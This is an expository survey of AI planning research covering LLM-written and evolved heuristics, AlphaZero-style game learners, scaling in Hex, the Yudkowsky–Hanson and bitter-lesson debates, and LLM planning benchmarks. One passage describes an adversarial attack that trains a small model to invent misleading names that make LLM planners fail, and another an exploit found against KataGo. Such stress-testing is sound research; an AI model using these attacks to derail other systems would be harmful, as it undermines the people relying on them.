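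The Spanner domain shows what domain knowledge can add. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so a worker who leaves too many behind can never finish. FF can't detect this problem because it ignores the facts that actions make false, so a used spanner still counts as usable and one is enough for every nut. All six general heuristics solved 30 problems, the same number as Pyperplan solved with no guidance. DeepSeek R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few.

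DeepSeek R1's heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, and the model calls for all the experiments cost around seven dollars. In 2002, experts did the same kind of work in whatever time they could find over two months. The comparison leaves out the computing time for testing candidate heuristics and the cost of training the language model, but someone who already has the model can get useful advice for a new domain in hours.

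### Combining planners

No heuristic in the table leads in every domain, and no whole planner did in 2002 either. FF was the fastest automatic planner on problems that didn't involve time, while LPG did best on those that did. One response is a *portfolio*, a planner that runs several methods in turn or chooses among them. Fast Downward Stone Soup, which gives each of many general methods a share of the running time, won the 2018 competition's track for finding plans of any length.

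Dividing the time among several methods reduces the size of the problems each can solve by less than one might expect. If the work doubles with each added object, a method given a sixth of the time falls behind by fewer than three objects. The possible gain depends on how much the methods differ. Using the best of the six general heuristics in each domain would have solved 345 problems, 21 more than the additive heuristic alone. Adding DeepSeek R1's heuristics to the choice would have raised the total to 412. Both totals assume that the best choice for each domain is made with hindsight. A real portfolio would sometimes choose badly or run out of time, but one that chose well for each problem, and not just for each domain, could solve more.

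The general heuristics evidently do poorly on many of the same problems, and even choosing perfectly among them brings no improvement in the Spanner domain. Specialised heuristics do better on some of these problems but poorly elsewhere. This favours a mixture of general and specialised methods over either kind alone.

### When specialised programs fail

A planner that must find the shortest plan needs a heuristic that never overestimates the distance to the goal. One way to get such a heuristic is to ignore most facts about a problem, solve what remains exactly and store the distances. For example, a planner could keep track of only the van and one parcel. The set of facts it keeps is called a pattern. Choosing good patterns is difficult.

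Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, had a language model write programs that each choose patterns for one domain. The model then revised the programs over 100 rounds, using the best versions from each round as the basis for the next. The final programs matched or beat the best general method in five of seven domains, but they solved only 61 of 210 problems in total, against 75 for the strongest general method.

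The general method's overall lead came entirely from Miconic, where it solved 20 problems and the specialised program solved 4. In the other six domains together, the specialised programs solved 57 and the general method solved 55. The general method tries small patterns systematically, and these capture most of what matters in running a lift. The evolved specialised program selected larger patterns that missed some of it. Domain knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee better performance, because the program has to use the right knowledge.

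*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) went further and used no separate search planner. For each domain, it used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to evolve a Python program that writes out a plan directly, much like the procedure of delivering parcels one at a time. The programs solved all 240 test problems in eight domains, while Fast Downward, with 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. On a scale where 1 means the shortest plan that any tested method found and 0 means no plan, the evolved programs averaged 0.91 and Fast Downward 0.93. Each program cost $1.82 on average to produce and then needed about half a second per problem.

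Two further tests showed limits of this approach. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, GPT-4o tried to write its own search program, which solved no puzzles, while Fast Downward solved most of them. Murray and colleagues then replaced the names of objects, actions and conditions in the original eight domains with generic labels such as "action1". The evolved programs solved none of the relabeled problems, although the rules were logically the same.

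The failure with generic labels suggests that the model relied on more than the rules to find a strategy. Names like "ferry" and "passenger" connect a domain to what the model learned about the world in training, whereas a general planner makes no use of them. Murray and colleagues had invented two of the eight domains, and the evolved programs solved every problem in both, so the model was not just recalling published benchmarks. In one of those two domains, however, the programs' plans were noticeably longer than Fast Downward's.

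### Improving the general heuristic

Language models can also work on the general method itself. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) used artificial evolution to produce C++ heuristics that work in any domain. Three language models took turns revising the programs. Candidates scored points for solving training problems and for solving them quickly, and the researchers kept a varied collection of parent programs, from fast and crude to slow and well informed. Some runs started from the FF heuristic and others from a "blind" heuristic that gives almost no guidance.

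The training problems came from ten domains and the 720 test problems from eight others, so the evolved heuristics could not have been tuned to the test domains. The best evolved heuristic solved 368 test problems. The best of 19 existing heuristics, again the additive one, solved 352, and FF solved 350. These totals can't be compared with those of Corrêa and colleagues, because two of the eight domains were different.

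A gain of 16 problems is modest, about 4.5 per cent, though the extra problems are probably much harder than average. The comparison also somewhat favours the evolved heuristics, because Gestrin and Seipp made 18 runs and picked out the best performers by their results on the test problems. Another heuristic they highlighted tied with the additive heuristic at 352 problems, and two others did worse, with 333 and 306.

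Even so, the small gain is notable because a few days of automated work improved results on this test more than the previous two decades of human design had. The additive heuristic and FF both date from around 2001, and no later heuristic in the comparison beat them. This is partly because the test used a simple search for any plan, while researchers had designed many of the later heuristics to find the shortest plan. Planners as a whole have also improved through better search and combinations of heuristics.

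The winning program was a variant of FF, although it came from a run that started with the blind heuristic. No one showed the models FF's code during that run, so the method must have come from their training. The program adds a penalty when several actions in the imaginary plan change the same thing, such as the van's location, because this often means that the simplification has hidden a conflict. It also adds a penalty for each goal still to be achieved. These corrections are short and mention no domain, and they helped on problems from domains that were not used in the evolution. The single-algorithm view predicts this, although the gain falls far short of a breakthrough.

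In 2018 Geffner wrote that learning programs can't produce a heuristic that is valid for all problems, because they can deal only with problems related to their experience. The evolved heuristic weakens that claim, since it applies to any problem in the standard notation. But the models had learned its main idea from people, so the experiment is better evidence that they can refine a general method than that they can invent one.

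Each run cost between about 16 and 33 dollars in model fees, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. The 18 runs together cost roughly 440 dollars, enough to pay for specialised heuristics in more than 500 domains at DeepSeek R1's price. Someone with a few important domains can therefore get a specialised heuristic for each one very cheaply, as long as there are training problems to test it on. A general heuristic is worth more to someone who doesn't know in advance which domain will come next.

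## Game-playing programs: one method, trained separately for each game

The planners in those contests got their heuristics from the rules of the domain, from human experts or from language models. A program can also learn a heuristic from its own practice. The best-known programs that do this play board games. Since 2017, researchers have used one learning method to produce superhuman programs for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

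### How AlphaZero learns

Traditional chess programs contain a lot of chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, as a typical example. Stockfish evaluated positions using hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety, took its first moves from an opening book, and looked up perfect play for endings with six or fewer pieces. It searched 70 million positions a second, using many chess-specific rules to decide which lines of play to skip.

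Silver and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, replaced all this with one neural network and a general search method. Their program, AlphaZero, starts with the rules of a game and a network with random parameters. It then repeats four steps:

1. For the current position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search tries out 800 lines of play from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried.
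3. The program counts how often the search tried each first move and uses these counts to choose what to play. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search counts and its estimates move towards the actual result.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that the move wins and tries it in 500 of the 800 lines. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 62.5 per cent. In similar positions, the network will then give the sacrifice a high probability from the start, and the search can use its 800 lines to look further ahead. The better network improves the search, which then provides better training targets for the network.

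After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 60 of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, about one for every 900 that Stockfish examined, so its learned heuristic let it play well with far less search.

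Specialised chess programs later regained the lead by adopting part of this approach. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network trained to judge positions but kept their hand-built, chess-specific search. Since then, Stockfish has usually finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, in the main computer championship.

### Learning the rules and keeping the settings

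AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed most of this requirement with a program called MuZero. MuZero turns the board or screen into a set of numbers and learns to predict how an action will change those numbers and how many points it will earn. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead to good predictions of moves, points and results. MuZero then uses this learned model to search ahead.

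MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record for average scores on 57 Atari video games. It still needed a list of the legal moves in the current position, and the researchers used somewhat different settings for board games and video games. It scored below the human testers in six of the Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero. In that game, the player has to follow a long route to a key before earning any points, so a beginner acting at random almost never gets a reward to learn from.

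Moving a learning program to a new kind of task usually took weeks of expert tuning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a program designed to avoid this. DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what would happen over the next 15 or so steps. It uses these predictions to train a network to choose the actions with the best predicted outcomes. When it acts, it follows this network without searching ahead.

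Using the same settings for every task was difficult partly because rewards vary so much in size. One task might give a single point and another a million, and settings that suit one will fail on the other. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a logarithm and rescales total rewards to a similar range. With these and other adjustments, it matched or beat tuned specialist methods on nearly all the benchmarks, which covered more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots. The researchers still adjusted the amount of training per step of experience to suit each benchmark, and they used a smaller network for the robots.

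DreamerV3 was also the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. A player must obtain 12 items in sequence, from a log to an iron pickaxe to the diamond. All ten training runs found at least one diamond, but by the end of training DreamerV3 succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of its attempts, each lasting up to half an hour. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The program earned a point for each of the 12 items, which broke one long planning problem into shorter ones.

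Researchers have since extended these methods. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds by training only on recorded data, without practising in the game. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) applies AlphaZero's loop to one-player tasks. Its only change to the algorithm is that the network learns to estimate future rewards instead of who will win. Training also now needs less computation. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), eight graphics processors trained a strong chess program from scratch in two and a half days, or about 480 processor-hours. AlphaZero's chess training used about 45,000, though on older and slower chips.

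### What carries over to the next game

AlphaZero used the same learning procedure, network design and settings for all three games, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. Plaat (2020) notes in *Learning to Play* that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero's chess network could not even take a Go board as input, because it was built for an 8 × 8 grid and a Go board has 19 × 19 points.

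Every new game therefore required new practice. In the table, TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks:

| Program and task | Practice | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,064 TPUs for 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 5,064 TPUs for 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 5,064 TPUs for 34 hours |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 20 billion frames | 40 TPUs for 12 hours |
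| DreamerV3, one Atari game | 200 million frames | 1 GPU for 7.7 days |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft diamonds | 100 million steps | 1 GPU for 8.9 days |
| DreamerV3, one simulated robot task | 500,000 steps | 1 GPU for about 7 hours |

Using one method but training it separately for each game is very close to what the general-learner view predicts. Supporters of the single-algorithm view could point to the search method, which is also the same in every game, but it is efficient only with a network trained for that game. Hafner and colleagues left a single model covering many domains to future work.

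These programs can also have surprising gaps in their skills. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program trained by self-play, using a weakness that another computer program had found. He slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones, a threat that a decent human player would notice. *Search-contempt* (2025) suggests that chess programs also practise on only a small fraction of the positions they could reach, and proposes a search method that would fill some of the gaps. Such gaps suggest that much of a program's skill consists of patterns from the positions it has practised, although researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside trained chess networks.

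### How strength grows with computation

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how additional computation affects play. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, because an existing program could play perfectly up to that size and he could compare his networks against it.

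Ten times as much training computation added about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, in the range between random and perfect play. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Play improved smoothly, without the jumps that a sudden key insight might cause.

Jones noticed that a much simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers, one for each unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Hex players might similarly have a pool of strategies that grows with computation, with the better strategy winning. But he accepted that the match could be a coincidence.

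In Jones's Hex results, each tenfold increase in computation adds 500 Elo points, so gaining 1,500 points takes 1,000 times the computation. This fits the common claim that AI needs exponentially more computation for equal gains. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so 500 points multiply them by about 18. Returns on computation therefore diminish when measured in rating points, but not when measured in the odds of winning.

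The computation needed for perfect play does not depend on a rating scale, and it grew exponentially, rising about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If this continued up to a 19 × 19 board, training would go from three hours to nearly 100,000 years on the same graphics card. Without a good heuristic, the computation would grow even faster. Between 3 × 3 and 9 × 9, the computation for perfect play increased about 118,000-fold, while the number of ways to fill the board with pieces and gaps rose from about 20,000 to more than 10³⁸. Learning made the growth much slower but still exponential, though results from seven small boards can't establish how the computation grows in general.

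Jones also found that a player with ten times as much training could keep its strength with about one-fifteenth as much search per move. Training can replace some search because it stores some of what search finds. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, since search deals with one position at a time while training has to prepare for all of them.

How much search helps a trained network depends on the domain. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 points for each tenfold increase in search. MuZero also kept improving at Go with more search. In Atari, however, it played well with almost none, and its scores stopped rising at about 100 simulated lines. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that its learned model was less accurate in Atari.

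Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses imaginary matches between agents to rate them on one-player tasks, and fits the same kind of line to those ratings. The same relationship holds in several domains, but a program must still be trained separately for each one.

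### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, learned only Go, using an earlier version of the same loop. It revived the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson over how much of intelligence is architecture and how much is accumulated content. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side. He argued that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and got a stronger player, with a simpler design that used one network instead of two. He also understood Hanson to expect developers to buy specialised parts from a large market of suppliers, and DeepMind had built the program without doing so.

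Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs improved. Within about two years, they went from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more and expected others. But programs that do many different things usually combine simple tools in very complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think that one more tool would change this. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both powerful and broad, such as the human brain. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if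 AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence mattered most.

Later game-playing programs give Yudkowsky some support on this test. MuZero handled many more games than AlphaZero with less built-in knowledge, and DreamerV3 covered a still wider range with nearly fixed settings. But the methods did not become simpler. When Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's adjustments one at a time, each proved critical for some tasks and made little difference to others, so this general learner still contains a small collection of specialized fixes. The range of tasks is also tiny compared with the world economy, which was Hanson's standard.

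AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence about where content comes from. It still needed a great deal of knowledge about Go, which it acquired by playing millions of games against itself and stored in its network. Hanson had argued from the history of innovation that content has to accumulate slowly across a large community. AlphaGo Zero shows that one learner can sometimes produce it in days, if it can get a lot of practice quickly.

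### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first. But as computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it eventually outperform those programs by a large margin. Sutton named search and learning as two such methods, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

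This is closer to the general-learner view than to the single-algorithm view. Sutton described the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thought programmers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

His chess example is less clear than he suggests. He credited the 1997 victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to massive search, but the winning program, IBM's Deep Blue, also used hand-designed chess knowledge, much as Stockfish did. AlphaZero, from 20 years later, is a better example.

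Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argued that learning systems still need human ingenuity, but for different tasks. People design the network, choose how to train it and often label the data. For example, most networks for recognising pictures are built to assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Learning this from scratch would take far more computation. Brooks also objected to the expense and energy use of large-scale training, and pointed out that people can learn from a handful of examples where a network may need billions.

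AlphaZero avoids part of this criticism because it needs no labelled data, but its network design assumes that nearby points on the board are related. That assumption suits Go particularly well. It fits chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move, but the same design worked there too. Brooks was still right that knowledge saves computation. *WallZero* (2026), which applies AlphaZero's method to the board game WallGo, cites earlier findings that game-specific features speed up training in Go and improve play in chess. Sutton had allowed for such gains in the short term, so much of the disagreement is about how long a researcher can wait for cheaper computation.

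The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted Sutton's history but asked which problems are similar enough to those solved by search and learning for the same methods to work. Games have several features that many other problems lack.

### Exact rules, cheap practice and a clear score

A board game has exact rules, so AlphaZero's model of it is never wrong. MuZero can learn the rules, but it still has to play the game an enormous number of times. At an hour each, AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess would take about 5,000 years. A surgeon or a government can't practise on that scale, and their mistakes do real harm. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings instead of practising in the real game, but someone has to supply recordings that show enough of what can happen.

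In two-player games, self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner playing another beginner wins about half its games, so it can learn what separates wins from losses. A hard puzzle such as Montezuma's Revenge doesn't adjust to the learner's skill in this way. Games also define success exactly, unlike the satellite problems in the 2002 planning competition, whose formal goals left out what people wanted.

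Some important problems have these features. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster matrix multiplication into a one-player game and trained a version of AlphaZero to play it. For 4 × 4 matrices in an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, the program found a method that needs 47 multiplications, while the best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. A general learner had discovered a specialised method for matrix multiplication, a problem that had served as an example for the patchwork view. A delivery company could use the same approach if it had an accurate simulator of its roads and customers and a numerical measure of how well a day's deliveries went.

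## Language models tested on planning problems

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but a single language model can attempt any problem described to it, so researchers can test the same model on delivery, lift and puzzle problems without retraining it. Until 2024, language models failed most of these tests. By 2026, the best models could solve about as many standard planning problems as the best planning programs.

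### Early failures and scrambled names

The main collection of tests, *PlanBench* (2022), is best known for its 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) described these problems to several models in plain English, with one solved example. GPT-4 solved 34 per cent and GPT-3 solved 1 per cent. Even after training on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems and their solutions, GPT-3 solved only about 20 per cent. In Logistics, a delivery domain, GPT-4 solved 14 per cent.

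The researchers then kept the rules but replaced the names of actions and conditions, using unrelated English words in one version and random strings in another. This makes no difference to a planner such as FF, but GPT-4's success rate fell to 4 per cent with unrelated words and 2 per cent with random strings. *PlanBench* attributed the model's earlier successes to pattern matching, because real reasoning should still have worked with the new names. When a later prompt included a dictionary for translating the new names back, GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent of the problems.

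A language model trained on planning problems can still fail when the actions are renamed. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested such a model on a version of Blocksworld in which "attack" meant picking up a block and "overcome" meant stacking it. The model solved none of the problems and tended to answer with the ordinary Blocksworld actions, which weren't in the description.

The first big improvement came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers). Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8 per cent of the 600 problems with normal names, 52.8 per cent with unrelated words and 37.3 per cent with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap in Logistics, where it solved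 94 per cent of the normal problems and 52 per cent of the scrambled ones.

Larger problems were still hard for o1-preview, which solved only 24 per cent of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Each of the small problems took it about 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the small problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

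### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which newspapers took as a sign that reasoning models had reached a limit. The study tested several models on four puzzles, each in gradually larger versions. Two of the puzzles were Blocksworld and the Towers of Hanoi. In a third, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

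In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Towers of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. Near that point the models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure for the Towers of Hanoi made almost no difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the Apple group had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models cut their answers short because the lists of moves were so long. Several models almost always succeeded when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Long lists also make mistakes more likely. A model that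 gets each token (a word or part of a word) right 99.9 per cent of the time has less than a 0.005 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

In a revised version, the Apple group dropped the impossible River Crossing problems but defended the rest. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and the models usually made their first mistake within 100 moves, long before they ran out of space. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc version in 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suspected that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with three or more pairs.

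Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Towers of Hanoi at a time, to rule out the length of the answer as the problem, but the model still began to fail at about eight discs. In River Crossing, it had little trouble with three pairs, and it could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which forces the pairs to split up.

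These results separate finding a method from carrying it out, which the original study had measured together. In the Towers of Hanoi, the models could state the method but couldn't carry it out hundreds of times without a mistake. In River Crossing, their success depended much more on whether the puzzle had a routine that was easy to find than on the number of people.

### Frontier models against the best planners

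In earlier work, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics for a search program. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), they set a much harder test, in which the models had to write the whole plan without using any tools. They later extended this test to a 2026 model.

The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems for each, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each prompt contained the formal rules of the domain, the problem, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A model had one attempt at each problem, and a separate program checked every action in its plan. For comparison, three classical planners had up to 30 minutes per problem.

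GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks and solved 234. In the table, "scrambled" means that the researchers had replaced every name with a random string:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
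|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini's lead depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Another classical planner, DecStar, did better than Scorpion Maidu in both Childsnack and Spanner. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use in each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than Gemini did, and 282 if Gemini were also an option. Like the heuristics that language models wrote, Gemini helps most where general planners are weak.

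Corrêa and colleagues point out that the models did especially well in domains where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, for example, a worker who picks up every spanner along the corridor will have enough at the end. Sokoban has no such routine, because one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. Gemini solved only 15 of the Sokoban problems.

Miconic fits this explanation less well. A lift can simply carry its passengers one at a time, and all three planners solved every problem, but Gemini failed on nine. It may have failed because the plans were long. One planner's solutions in Miconic had up to 1,438 steps, and a single wrong action makes the whole plan invalid. Rovers, where Gemini did worst relative to Scorpion Maidu, also had plans of more than 1,000 steps. If length is the cause, some of these failures resemble those in the Towers of Hanoi, where the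 models knew a method but made a mistake while applying it.

Corrêa and colleagues found both general problem-solving techniques and strategies for particular domains in Gemini's chains of reasoning, which Google lets users read. In Blocksworld, the model often used the standard shortcut of first putting every block on the table, which it could easily have learned from textbooks.

The planners ran on one processor core with eight gigabytes of memory and typically needed only seconds for the problems they solved. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. The comparison covered only finding a valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, and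 a language model can't guarantee that its plan is the shortest.

### How much the names matter

When the names in the problems were scrambled, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer problems, GPT-5 solved 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer, though Gemini's chains of reasoning became much longer.

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite their scrambled names. For instance, it identified Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Its success does not seem to have depended on recognition, because scrambling the names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it often recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four.

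Each model had only one attempt per problem, so small differences mean little. In Transport, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more problems with scrambled names than with normal ones. The chains of reasoning are also an incomplete record, since a network can use what it has learned about lifts without writing the word "lift". Still, a system that relied mainly on familiar words could not have solved 134 of 180 problems in domains it didn't recognise.

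Weaker models depend much more on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems and tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. It solved 67.5 per cent with the normal names, 47.5 per cent with half replaced and 40 per cent with all replaced.

Misleading names in a planning problem can lower a language model's success rate more than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models fail. In one simple task, a character in a grid has to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83 per cent of the time with the normal names, 73 per cent with random English words and 14 per cent with the invented names.

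Yet when the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the invented names meant, it usually could, and it then planned well using its own translations. This is a clear advance on GPT-4, which had gained little even from a ready-made dictionary. But DeepSeek-R1 often failed when it had to interpret the names and plan at the same time, which suggests its planning skill was tied to familiar descriptions. Obadinma and Zhu tested only models from 2025, so their results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness.

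### Acting step by step and spotting impossible goals

An AI agent has to act as well as write plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models, including some older and weaker ones, on 50 problems from five domains, two of them new. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable problems by writing a complete plan. When the models had to act one step at a time, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40 per cent.

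In principle, acting should be no harder than writing a plan, because an agent could read the description, work out the whole plan and then carry it out. It could also check the current state before each action, but the agents in this test mostly did not do so.

The models also recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the unsolvable problems. In Blocksworld, o1-preview had recognised 27 per cent. A planner can prove that a small problem has no solution by searching every reachable state. A model that looks for a familiar routine may instead produce a plausible plan that doesn't work. More elaborate prompts, including one that made the models explore several lines of reasoning, used 5 to 22 times as many tokens but brought no clear improvement.

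### One method or many strategies

GPT-5 solved more problems than GPT-4.1 in all eight domains, which gives some support to the single-algorithm view. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause was training for problems that require reasoning. Improvement in all eight domains is hard to explain if each needs its own separate advance. However, OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models, and a better general learner could equally have learned better strategies for each domain.

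If the models had one powerful search method, it should show in their written reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that language models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked fewer moves ahead than people do. Models that considered more alternatives played better, but looking further ahead made no additional difference. This makes it less likely that long chains of reasoning succeed by deep search, although a board game against an opponent differs from a delivery problem.

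Evidence also suggests that planning skill has separable parts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. The first was recognizing which actions are possible now and what they would change, and the second was recognizing which situations are reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second, and strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other.

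Such statistics, like the *g* factor in people, can't identify the underlying algorithm. Classical planners use both kinds of information within a single search, so one method could account for both abilities. But the result is evidence against the idea that improving a model's reasoning improves every part of planning equally.

The best evidence about how a model might combine generality with specialised methods comes from *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026). In this study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for each of 13 domains, meant to solve every problem in that domain. Ten of the programs solved all six trial problems at the first attempt, and the other three did so after one correction. For seven of the domains, the model also proved at the first attempt that its program would always find a plan when one exists, and a proof-checking program accepted the proofs. A proof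 is much stronger evidence than a few solved problems because it covers every problem in the domain, including those too large to test.

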